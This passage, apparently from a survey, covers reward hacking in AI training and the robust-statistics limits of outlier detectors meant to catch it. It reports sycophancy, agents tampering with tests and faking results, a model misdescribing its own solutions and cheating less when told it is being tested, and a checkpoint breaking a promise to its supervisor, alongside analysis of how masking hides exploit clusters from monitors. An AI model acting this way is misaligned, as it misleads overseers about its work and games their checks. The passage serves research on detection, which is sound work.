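Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good", and the small share of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but none of the checks before release measured it. OpenAI released the model based on the positive evaluation and A/B test results,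 despite the testers' impressions.

By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when metrics look good.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the responses. A policy that had learned to please users would therefore pass it. OpenAI published no figures for how much more often the model flattered people, so outsiders cannot say how far the distribution of responses had shifted.

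### Exploits that people notice

Repetitive or garbled text is much easier to catch. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Paulus and colleagues trained a summarizer on ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, and got barely readable summaries. Anyone who checked a few would have rejected them. Singhal and colleagues expect repetitive text to have a higher KL divergence from the SFT model, so an automatic monitor might catch it too.

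Off-topic content can also reveal an exploit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 adding unrelated string-parsing code to its answer because a hidden grading script checked for that pattern.

Some exploits stand out because their scores are abnormally high. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, describes agents getting "impossibly high scores" by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. A z-score on the proxy reward would be enough to detect these exploits.

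Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied exploits that appear suddenly as a policy becomes more capable. They trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped sharply, which they call a phase transition.

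In one traffic simulation, the policy controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true goal is to keep the average commute short, but the proxy is average speed. Small policies merge and slow the other cars a little. Larger ones stop their cars on the ramp, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely and raises average speed but strands the passengers on the ramp. Anyone watching the road would notice this, but a forecast based on the smaller policies would not have predicted it, because their behavior gave no sign of the change.

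### Polynomaly

Since sudden shifts are hard to forecast, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called Polynomaly to test whether detectors could recognize them afterwards. Each of its five tasks includes a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and 10 to 23 other policies of varying sizes. One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous ones. The detector must tell the two groups apart without access to the true reward.

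The detectors run the unknown policy in the simulation. At regular intervals, they compare the probabilities it gives to each possible action with those the trusted policy would give in the same situation. Two formulas, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, turn each comparison into a number that is zero when the policies agree. The detector's score for the whole run is either the mean of these numbers or their range (the largest minus the smallest). In the table, "misweighting" means that the proxy gives the right goals the wrong weights, "scope" that it measures only part of the system, and "ontological" that it replaces the real goal with a different quantity or leaves part of the goal out.

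| Task | AUROC, mean Jensen-Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger | Problematic policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway bottleneck, misweighting | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% | 9 of 12 |
| Highway merge, misweighting | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 7 of 10 |
| Highway merge, scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 9 of 16 |
| Highway merge, ontological | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% | 7 of 23 |
| Epidemic, ontological | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% | 6 of 13 |

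Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The mean scores made misweighted rewards look easy to detect and ontological errors look hard. The mean Jensen-Shannon detector did slightly worse than chance on the epidemic task, but the range score had its best result there. So the policies behaved differently from the trusted one in a way that a detector could use, but averaging over the run had hidden the difference.

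Pan and colleagues conclude only that different detectors suit different tasks, but the epidemic policies suggest a likely reason. The epidemic proxy omits political cost, and the larger policy exploits this by tightening restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before the public can see signs of an outbreak. If the two policies mostly agree but differ sharply on a few decisive days, the mean distance between them is small but the range is large. A misweighted traffic reward may instead change driving slightly at every moment, which would make the mean better for detection.

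The choice of trusted policy may matter too. In the ontological merge task, the trusted policy is a tiny network with one hidden layer of 4 units, whereas in the misweighted merge task it has two layers of 96. A larger policy could easily drive differently from the tiny one without doing harm, and a detector that measures distance between policies would still give it a higher anomaly score.

These are small samples. The epidemic task has six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, so its AUROC is based on 42 pairs. Random scores would give an average AUROC of 50% with a standard deviation of about 17 points, so 45.2% is consistent with chance and 88.1% is only 2.3 standard deviations above it. The bottleneck task has only three acceptable policies, so each accounts for a third of the result. The detectors also had the advantage of judging policies that had not been trained against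 them, and Pan and colleagues warn that this would change if developers used detectors in training.

### Visible cheating in late 2026

Frontier models now mostly work as agents, and their best-known exploits are forms of cheating: tampering with tests, looking up answers or faking results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that a model cheated in 80% of attempts in METR's 2025 experiments, and that asking it not to cheat made no difference.

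The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals on some tests. At the start of December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of cases, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

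A comparison between developers does not establish a trend, and earlier tests from 2026 gave mixed results. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found reward hacking rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. Rogero's review cites METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June, cheated more often on one set of tasks than any other public model METR had tested on those tasks. The studies Rogero covers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more.

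*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports some direct evidence of improvement between Claude versions. In an environment with a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. Across a wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two models had tied in Gray Swan's test.

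Adding one sentence to tell the models that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model may therefore be less honest elsewhere than its low rate in an obvious test suggests. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong. Reading more closely, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. An inspector who relied on the model's explanations would have passed these runs. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls its results very tentative.

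### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Even a model that never visibly cheats might be trying to win the grader's approval rather than do what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking, and in July 2026 they published a way to measure it. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same thing, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart. There is no exploit in these cases, because the reward is deserved, but a reward-seeking model would exploit any grader mistake it could anticipate.

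Their method changes what the model has learned about the grader. They take two copies of a model and fine-tune each on invented documents, such as news articles and research papers. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain coding style and a developer who wants the opposite style. For the other copy, they swap the preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style that the grader in its documents rewards, the model is following the grader, and the size of the difference between the copies measures how strongly it does so.

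Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, though the size of the increase varied between evaluations. Preferences between other authorities, such as users and the developer, changed comparatively little.

They also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs after reading in documents that the grader rewards finished tasks, and in 9% after reading that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. Without the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise in nearly 87% of runs, so the 9% rate depended on reading that the grader rewards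 honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Højmark and colleagues, describes a check on models that another group had trained to reward-hack. The gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, rose from 33 to 86 points after that training. It changed far less for a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched its makers' impression that the model had learned to reward-hack only weakly. The o3 checkpoints are not a released product, so the results are little evidence of how common reward-seeking is in models that people use. But they show that a model's outputs can look right while its reasons for them change during training.

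### Smooth or abrupt, depending on the measurement

Length bias seems to be the standard example of the smooth exploits that the calculations for normally distributed rewards predicted. Yet on WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues found little overlap between the lengths of answers before and after reinforcement learning, a much larger shift than in the worked example of quality and length. A reader would find a 230-token answer unremarkable, but many of the answers after reinforcement learning would be outliers to a program that counts tokens and uses the SFT model as its baseline.

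The cars parked on the highway ramp, by contrast, behave conspicuously, and this behaviour appears suddenly as policies grow, but both mean scores in that task were close to chance. True reward changed abruptly with model size, but this did not guarantee a large average distance between action probabilities.

Whether reward hacking is visible can also depend on how many prompts are averaged together. Abahana trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, and compared the change in proxy reward with the change in an AI judge's score, both on average and prompt by prompt. In 3 of 12 settings, the averages showed no reward hacking while some individual prompts did. Averages can hide local failures, but this experiment is weak evidence that they did, because it counted even the smallest movement in opposite directions as reward hacking. In one of the three settings, the proxy reward rose and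 the judge's score fell on 19 prompt comparisons, while the reverse happened on another 19. Random variation in the responses would produce the same pattern.

The distinction is still useful, because an impossible score is extreme on a measure that every developer already watches, whereas many other exploits are extreme only on measures that nobody would think to use until they knew about the exploit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A single mention did not look like a problem, and no training metric spiked. OpenAI discovered the habit after users complained that the model was overfamiliar and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions asked colleagues to include the two words in a check of verbal tics. The check showed that use of "goblin"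 in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

Splitting the data by personality setting made the pattern much clearer. ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creatures higher.

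The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality, where training had rewarded it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality as with it. OpenAI found many examples of the habit in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data, so a detector that used the SFT model's responses as its baseline would have treated some mentions of goblins as normal.

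## Breakdown points, masking and swamping

An outlier detector cannot find exploits that its baseline already treats as normal, like the goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Robust statistics, the study of partly corrupted data, can show how many exploits a baseline can contain before a detector fails. The contamination share, written ε, is the share of corrupted points in a data set. Some detectors fail when ε is 10% or less, while others can tolerate almost 50%, depending mainly on how they calculate the baseline's centre and spread.

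### The breakdown point

The breakdown point of an estimate, such as the mean of n points, is the smallest share k/n for which replacing k of the points with freely chosen values can move the estimate arbitrarily far from its original value. Frank Hampel introduced the concept in his 1968 doctoral thesis, and David Donoho and Peter Huber published this finite-sample version in 1983. Most people now use their version, and *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) builds on it.

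The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single large enough value can move it arbitrarily far. The median's is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is about one half. In *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (2005), Davies and Gather try to raise the median of 20 points from a standard normal distribution to 100 by moving points about 200 units to the right, one at a time. After nine moves the median is still near zero, and the tenth takes it to about 100.

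Some statisticians prefer to define the breakdown point by adding bad points to a clean sample instead of replacing good ones. Serfling (2009), in *Inequalities Relating Addition and Replacement Type Finite Sample Breakdown Points*, proves that the two definitions agree in large samples. He also gives an example between the two extremes, the Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of points and breaks down at about 29%.

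A z-score also needs a measure of spread, and the standard deviation breaks down as easily as the mean. The usual robust substitute is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the points' distances from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it equal the standard deviation for normal data. A spread of zero also counts as breakdown, since the detector divides by it.

If no two points are equal, the MAD's breakdown point is also about one half. With repeated values it can be far lower. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives a sample of eleven points, five of which equal 1.3. Changing one more point to 1.3 makes six of the eleven identical, so the MAD falls to zero and the breakdown point is only 1/11. The paper also describes a modified MAD that raises the breakdown point to 3/11, the highest possible for that sample.

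This problem arises in practice when monitoring text. If most responses contain no bullet points, the MAD of the bullet count is zero before any exploit appears, and a response with a single bullet gets an infinite score.

### Why the limit is one half

Davies and Gather prove that a translation equivariant estimate of a sample's centre has a breakdown point of at most about one half. An estimate is translation equivariant if adding 5 to every data point adds 5 to the estimate, as it does for the mean and the median.

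To prove this, take six points and add a large number λ to three of them, which corrupts half the sample. Now subtract λ from all six. The three points that moved return to where they started, and the other three end up far away on the opposite side, so half of this second sample is also corrupted. But the estimate must be exactly λ lower for the second sample than for the first, so it cannot stay near its original value for both.

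Estimates without this property can do better. If a developer knows in advance that the centre lies between 0 and 10, an estimate confined to that range cannot break down, whatever the data. A constant is the extreme case. A detector that uses a fixed centre and spread, calculated from the SFT model's responses, is using constants, because nothing the policy writes can affect them.

A constant can still be wrong. Davies and Gather mention that German insurance companies must use life expectancies specified by law. If the figure for men were fixed at 75 years, they suggest, the companies would notice but survive. A figure of 65 would ruin them, because it is much further from how long men actually live.

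### How a cluster hides itself

Exploits often resemble one another, since training reinforces whatever scores well. Suppose that a share ε of the baseline consists of exploits that all lie at the same distance d from the mean of the good responses, which have a standard deviation of s. The mean of the whole baseline is then εd above the good responses' mean, and its variance is (1 − ε)s² + ε(1 − ε)d². Each exploit therefore has a z-score of

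z = (1 − ε)d / √( (1 − ε)s² + ε(1 − ε)d² )

Leaving out the s² term makes the denominator smaller, so z is always less than

(1 − ε)d / √( ε(1 − ε)d² ) = √( (1 − ε)/ε )

This ceiling on the exploits' z-score does not depend on how far away they are, because moving them further away raises the standard deviation almost as fast as it raises their distance from the mean. When ε is 10%, the ceiling is exactly 3, so a detector with a threshold of 3 can never flag a tight cluster that makes up 10% or more of its baseline, an effect called masking.

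The ceiling also explains why the stray reading in Iglewicz and Hoaglin's sample of twenty had a z-score of only 4.2. The ceiling for one reading in twenty is 4.25 with the usual formula for a sample's standard deviation, so a reading of 17 million would have scored hardly any higher. In a sample of ten or fewer, no reading can have a z-score as high as 3.

The median and MAD do much better, up to a point. The table assumes that the good responses follow a standard normal distribution and the exploits form a tight cluster. The robust score is the distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD.

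| Cluster's share of the baseline | Ceiling on the cluster's z-score | Its z-score at distance 6 | Its robust score at distance 6 | Distance at which its robust score reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.36 | 3.49 | 5.57 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 2.65 | 5.12 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 1.87 | 4.11 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 1.53 | 1.46 | 2.96 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.75 | 9.6 |

At 20%, the cluster raises the mean to 1.2 and the standard deviation to 2.56, which gives a z-score of about 1.9. The median rises only to 0.32 and the scaled MAD to 1.38, so the robust score is about 4.1 and the detector flags the whole cluster. By 30%, the robust score at the same distance falls just below 3. The median and MAD have moved far enough to hide a cluster 6 standard deviations away, even though the contamination is still below their breakdown point of one half.

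Removing suspicious points one at a time does not solve the problem, because the rest of the cluster keeps the estimates where they are. Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, say that many people find masking hard to believe, since they expect outliers to stick out. Masking also affects recent methods. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) looks for the small set of points that most influences the result of an analysis and describes cases where one outlier hides the effect of another.

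### When the good points look abnormal

Suppose the cluster grows to 60% of the baseline, still at distance 6, and its members have a standard deviation of 0.1. The median now lies inside the cluster, at about 5.9, and the scaled MAD is about 0.29. A typical good response, at zero, has a robust score of about −20, so the detector flags hardly any exploits but practically every good response, which is swamping. The ordinary z-score is −1.2 for a typical good response and 0.8 for an exploit, so it avoids swamping only because it flags nothing.

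Swamping does not require a majority of bad points. Block tests check whether the b most extreme points in a sample are outliers as a group, and one enormous value can cause the test to label all of them outliers. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) simulated such tests with blocks of one to ten points. Swamping was pervasive even with a single large outlier, and masking was worse when the outliers were close together.

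Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli (2009), in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers*, analyze six measurements on each of 100 forged Swiss banknotes, a data set in which the bad points are the majority from the start. They use forward search, which starts from a small, unremarkable subset and repeatedly adds the closest remaining notes, recalculating the centre and spread each time. The distance to the next note jumped once the subset held about 85 notes. The last 15 formed a loose cluster, which they suggest may be the work of a second forger.

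All 100 notes were forgeries, but the method treated 85 of them as normal. The stories that shared an opening line in Raychev and colleagues' experiment could pass as normal in the same way.

The forward search also shows masking as it happens. Once the first of the 15 notes joined the subset, it pulled the estimates towards the cluster, so the next note looked less remote.

### Outlier regions

Whether a detector has missed an outlier depends on what counts as one. Davies and Gather (1993), in *The identification of multiple outliers*, define an outlier by its position relative to the distribution of good points. Where it came from does not matter. For p features whose good values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the outlier region contains every x with

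(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) > χ²(p; 1 − α)

The left side is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The right side is the value that a good point exceeds with probability α. In a large sample some good points will fall in any fixed region, so Davies and Gather proposed making the region smaller as the sample grows. Costa and Hennig (2026), in *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data*, give the formula as

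αₙ = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/n)

With this choice, the probability that a clean sample of n points contains any outlier is β. For β = 5% and n = 100, αₙ is about 0.0005, which for a single feature puts the boundary 3.5 standard deviations from the mean. For n = 31,000, the number of prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the boundary is at about 4.8 standard deviations.

By this definition, most responses in a smooth exploit are not outliers. In the worked example of quality and length, fewer than one in a thousand responses at t = 2 would be more than 4.8 standard deviations from the baseline's average length, so a perfect outlier detector would pass all the others.

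For points in the outlier region, *The Masking Breakdown Point of Multivariate Outlier Identification Rules* (Becker and Gather, 1997) studies how masking depends on the estimates inside the detector. The masking breakdown point is the smallest share of bad points that can hide an outlier lying arbitrarily far away. For the ordinary z-score, two bad points are enough. Suppose 998 responses follow a standard normal distribution, one lies at 100 and one at 10,000. The last response raises the standard deviation to about 316, so the response at 100 has a z-score of only 0.28. Estimates with a high breakdown point prevent this masking.

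They do not guarantee that a detector will find moderately distant outliers. *The Largest Nonidentifiable Outlier* (Becker and Gather, 2000) uses simulations to find how far from the centre an outlier can lie before several robust rules detect it. The last column of the table above gives this distance for a tight cluster and a rule based on the median and MAD. With 40% contamination, exploits can lie up to 9.6 standard deviations away without reaching the threshold.

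### Robust distances

The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean and the covariance matrix, so it has the same weakness as the z-score. Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) proposed replacing both with highly robust estimates and called the results robust distances.

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) is a common way to get such estimates. The determinant of a covariance matrix measures the size of a cloud of points, and MCD searches for the h points out of n that form the smallest cloud. Their mean is the estimated centre, and their rescaled covariance matrix is the estimated spread. Checking every subset would take too long, so the standard program, FAST-MCD, starts from random subsets. For each one, it calculates every point's distance from the subset's centre and keeps the h closest points as the new subset. This step never increases the determinant, and the program repeats it until the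 subset stops changing.

The MCD's breakdown point is about (n − h)/n. It can reach 50% if h is just over half the sample, but Hubert and colleagues typically set h to three quarters of the sample, which lowers the breakdown point to 25% and makes the estimates more precise. They cite a textbook that describes 10% outliers as quite common.

Their main example comes from a Philips factory that had just started a new production line for a television part. Engineers took nine measurements on each of 677 parts. The ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed only a few isolated outliers. Robust distances showed that nearly all the parts from number 491 to number 565 were abnormal, and the engineers found an explanation. These 75 parts were 11% of the sample. The ceiling derived above also applies to the Mahalanobis distance of a cluster's centre, and it is 2.8 for a cluster that makes up 11% of the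 sample. A typical good part with nine measurements has a distance of about 3, so the centre of the abnormal group could not have looked unusual.

A group that stands out isn't necessarily defective. In a survey of 132,402 objects in the night sky, the data looked like a single population under ordinary distances, but robust distances separated a second group from the majority. The majority turned out to be mostly stars, and the second group mostly galaxies.

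Many features of a response, such as a judge's rating from 1 to 5, are not continuous measurements. Costa and Hennig extend the MCD to such data and prove that extreme enough outliers remain detectable after a limited number of arbitrary replacements. But a five-point rating cannot be arbitrarily extreme, so if ratings are the only data, their approach can identify outliers only through unusual combinations of several ratings.

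### Tight clusters close to the data

Robust distances work best when the outliers are far away. In *Using Angles to Identify Concentrated Multivariate Outliers*, Juan and Prieto (2001) tested four programs on normal data with a small, dense cluster of outliers. They used 100 samples for each setting, each with ten times as many points as features.

With five features and 10% of the points in a cluster 6.65 standard deviations away, FAST-MCD found all the outliers in 98 samples. With 20% of the points in the cluster, it found them all in none of the samples, and doubling the distance raised the count to only 59. With 20 features, it never succeeded at 10% contamination, even with the cluster 22.4 standard deviations away. The Stahel-Donoho estimator, which projects the data onto many directions and measures how far each point lies from the rest, succeeded every time at that distance but never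 at half the distance.

The MCD's own criterion explains much of this. A dense cluster has almost no spread of its own, so including it makes the cloud longer in one direction but thinner in all the others. If a share a of the chosen subset comes from a cluster at distance k, and the rest are good points with p features and a variance of 1, the determinant is about

(1 − a)ᵖ × (1 + ak²)

compared with 1 for good points alone. With 10% contamination and h just over half the sample, a is about 0.18. With 5 features and k = 6.65, the determinant is about 3.3, so the method leaves the cluster out. With 20 features and k = 11.2, it is about 0.43, so the method prefers a subset that includes the outliers. (This calculation ignores the fact that the method also picks the most central good points, which favours the cluster slightly more.) Moving the cluster far enough away would reverse the preference,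 and this is all that a high breakdown point guarantees.

Masking and swamping can then occur together. In one sample with 20 features and 10% contamination, all four programs missed every outlier, and two would have flagged many good points. Juan and Prieto suggest using directions as well as distances, because the members of a cluster all lie in nearly the same direction from the centre, while standardized normal data spread evenly in all directions.

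Approximate algorithms can also fail below the theoretical breakdown point. Filzmoser (2005) reports in *Identification of Multivariate Outliers* that when FAST-MCD's developers tested it on 1,000 points with 30 features, it gave the correct solution only up to 24% contamination, even though the outliers were distant.

Robust distances can produce false alarms too. Riani and colleagues tested several robust methods on clean normal data, with thresholds set to give a false alarm in 1% of samples. One method gave false alarms in 88.6%. Filzmoser tested outlier rules on good data with heavier tails than a normal distribution, plus 10% outliers. Rousseeuw and van Zomeren's rule found all the outliers but also flagged 20% of the good points. A stricter rule by Becker and Gather flagged only 5% of the good points but missed 43% of the outliers.

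### Where the bad points come from

The damage that a given share of contamination can do depends on how the bad points arise. Random errors are the mildest case. If a faulty measurement affects 20% of responses, and the errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, the median of a standard normal baseline stays at zero.

In Huber's 1964 contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the good distribution and the rest from any distribution an adversary chooses. The adversary cannot see the sample and can only add points to it. With ε = 20%, the most damaging choice is to put all the bad points far to one side, which moves the median to 0.32.

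An adaptive adversary looks at the sample before choosing which points to replace. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, calls this the strong contamination model. If the adversary replaces the lowest 20% of the points with high ones, the new median is the old 70th percentile, or 0.52.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, show that hiding the data from an adversary adds little protection if data are plentiful. They compare an adversary that sees the sample with one that can make the same kinds of change but must commit to them beforehand. Any method that withstands the second can withstand the first if it is run on a random subset of a much larger sample. The larger sample is sometimes necessary. For example, if the adversary can see the sample before deleting points, estimating how many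 values a uniform distribution can take may require roughly the square of the number of samples otherwise needed.

*Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) notes that against a weaker adversary, whose corruption does not depend on the data, an estimate can still converge on the truth when most of the data are outliers. This does not contradict the limit of one half, because the proof of that limit relies on bad points that are a shifted copy of the good ones. Davies and Gather similarly observe that it may be possible to find a small set of points lying very close to a straight line even if the other 99% of the data are noise.

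Reward hacking could involve any of these kinds of contamination. Raters' careless mistakes are close to random, and a batch of responses that share one exploit resembles Huber's model. A policy trained against a detector is closer to an adaptive adversary, because its exploits change in response to what the detector flags.

### Harm below the breakdown point

Breakdown means arbitrarily large error, so an estimate that has not broken down can still be wrong enough to matter. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, Kamath gives the median's error as roughly proportional to 1/√n + ε, where n is the number of data points and ε is the fraction that are corrupted. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, and no other estimate can improve on this rate.

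With 20% contamination, an adaptive adversary can shift the baseline's centre by at most 0.52. In the example of quality and length, average true value starts to fall once average length is 0.63 standard deviations above the baseline, so a shift of 0.52 would hide most of that increase in length.

The adversary can also alter a sample without leaving any outliers. By replacing about 20% of a standard normal sample, it can produce one that looks exactly like a sample from a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 0.5. It would remove points where the shifted distribution has lower density than the original and add points where it has higher density. No estimate based on the altered sample alone could reveal the change.

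Smooth exploits have the same effect without any adversary. A shift of δ standard deviations is equivalent to replacing a share 2Φ(δ/2) − 1 of the sample, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. For the length shift of 1.6 standard deviations at t = 2, this share is 58%, which is above the breakdown point of the median and the MAD. Even with the median and MAD, a detector that recalculated its baseline from the policy's latest responses would flag about 0.3% of them for their length, the same share as before training.

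## How much of the data is corrupted

Corruption can enter RLHF in two places. Some of the preference labels that train the reward model may be wrong, but this share is usually small and doesn't change after collection. The policy's outputs may also contain exploits, and their share changes during training because rewarded outputs become more common. In some experiments, exploits have grown from about 1% of the data to more than 80%, far past the 50% at which even the median breaks down.

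### Rewards that are wrong in a few situations

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* what an agent can learn if some of its rewards are false. Their agent moves between states that each have a true reward between 0 and 1, but it sees only an observed reward, which may differ. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so the observed reward there is 1 whatever the true reward is.

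Without further assumptions, the robot cannot learn to avoid the shower. Regret is the amount by which an agent's true reward falls short of the best policy's, and Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs every possible world with one in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent must then behave identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to exactly 1 per step, so a higher reward in one world means an equally lower reward in the other.

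Limiting the corruption to a few states does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent can reach any state and stay there, high true rewards are plentiful, and at most two of 1,000 states are corrupt. An agent that maximizes observed reward can still have a regret of 0.999 per step, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. An agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize its expected true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

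If 0.2% of the 1,000 rewards were corrupted, their median would hardly change. But the agent looks for the state with the highest reward and stays there, so 0.2% of the states can supply nearly all of its experience.

One solution is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should be standing in the shower. If at most q states give false information, a majority vote of more than 2q states always gives the true reward, so the limit is again that less than half of the information can be false. Information from a single state known to be safe would also be enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows neither method, because the agent learns about a state's reward only when it is in that state.

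The other escape is to optimize less. A quantilising agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If a share ε of states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √ε, and regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √ε)²

This is 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 when 1% are, and 0.53 when 10% are. The guarantee is good only when genuine high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

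### Learning from corrupted preferences

Breakdown theory applies most directly to preference data, since developers collect a fixed set of comparisons and some share ε of them is bad. The cause may be carelessness or poisoning, where someone plants false data on purpose. Ordinary disagreement between raters does not count as corruption, because the Bradley-Terry model already allows for it.

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) designed methods with provable guarantees for this problem. They assume that rewards are a linear function of known features. The attacker inspects all N comparisons and then changes up to εN of them, altering the stated preference, the features of the responses, or both. They call this Huber contamination, although an attacker who sees the data first is closer to what Kamath calls strong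 contamination.

Their main change is to replace ordinary maximum likelihood with a trimmed version, which looks for the reward parameters θ and the subset S of (1 − ε)N comparisons that maximize

Σ over S of log P_θ(the recorded preference)

An exact solution is hard to compute, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It keeps the 1 − ε share of comparisons that the current reward function makes most probable, then refits the reward function to those. It stops when the improvement falls below ε². FAST-MCD works similarly, but uses distances instead of probabilities. The alternation handles only false preferences, so before alternating, the algorithm rescales the features with a robust covariance estimate and filters them. Finally, a reinforcement learning method that is robust to corruption trains a policy on the fitted reward.

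Even with unlimited data, the policy may fall short of the best one by an amount that depends on ε. The bound on this shortfall shrinks as the data get cleaner, at a rate that depends on what the comparisons cover.

| Assumption about the comparisons | Bound on the shortfall grows like | Effect of cutting ε to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| They vary enough in every direction of feature space | almost ε | Bound falls almost 16-fold |
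| They vary in the directions that matter for the target policy, and also cover its average features | √ε | Bound falls 4-fold |
| They vary in the directions that matter for the target policy | ε^(1/4) | Bound halves |

The first guarantee also requires ξ ≥ 5ε, where ξ measures how much the comparisons vary in the direction they cover least. This condition is severe when there are many features. Suppose each response is a single step with a feature vector of length at most 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then at most 4. This is split across d directions, so ξ is at most 4/d and ε is at most 0.8/d. With the 4,096 features of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model, the guarantee would cover at most about 0.02% contamination, or about 59 comparisons in 300,000. The method might well work with more contamination, but the proof would not apply.

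Trimming is a kind of outlier detection, because it discards the comparisons that fit worst. If most raters favour long answers, the comparisons that reward length fit well, and the algorithm may discard some of the few that favour short answers. The strong length bias that Singhal and colleagues found in reward models could therefore survive trimming. The developer must also give the algorithm a value for ε.

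Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the same problem with several agents.

### How the hacked share grows

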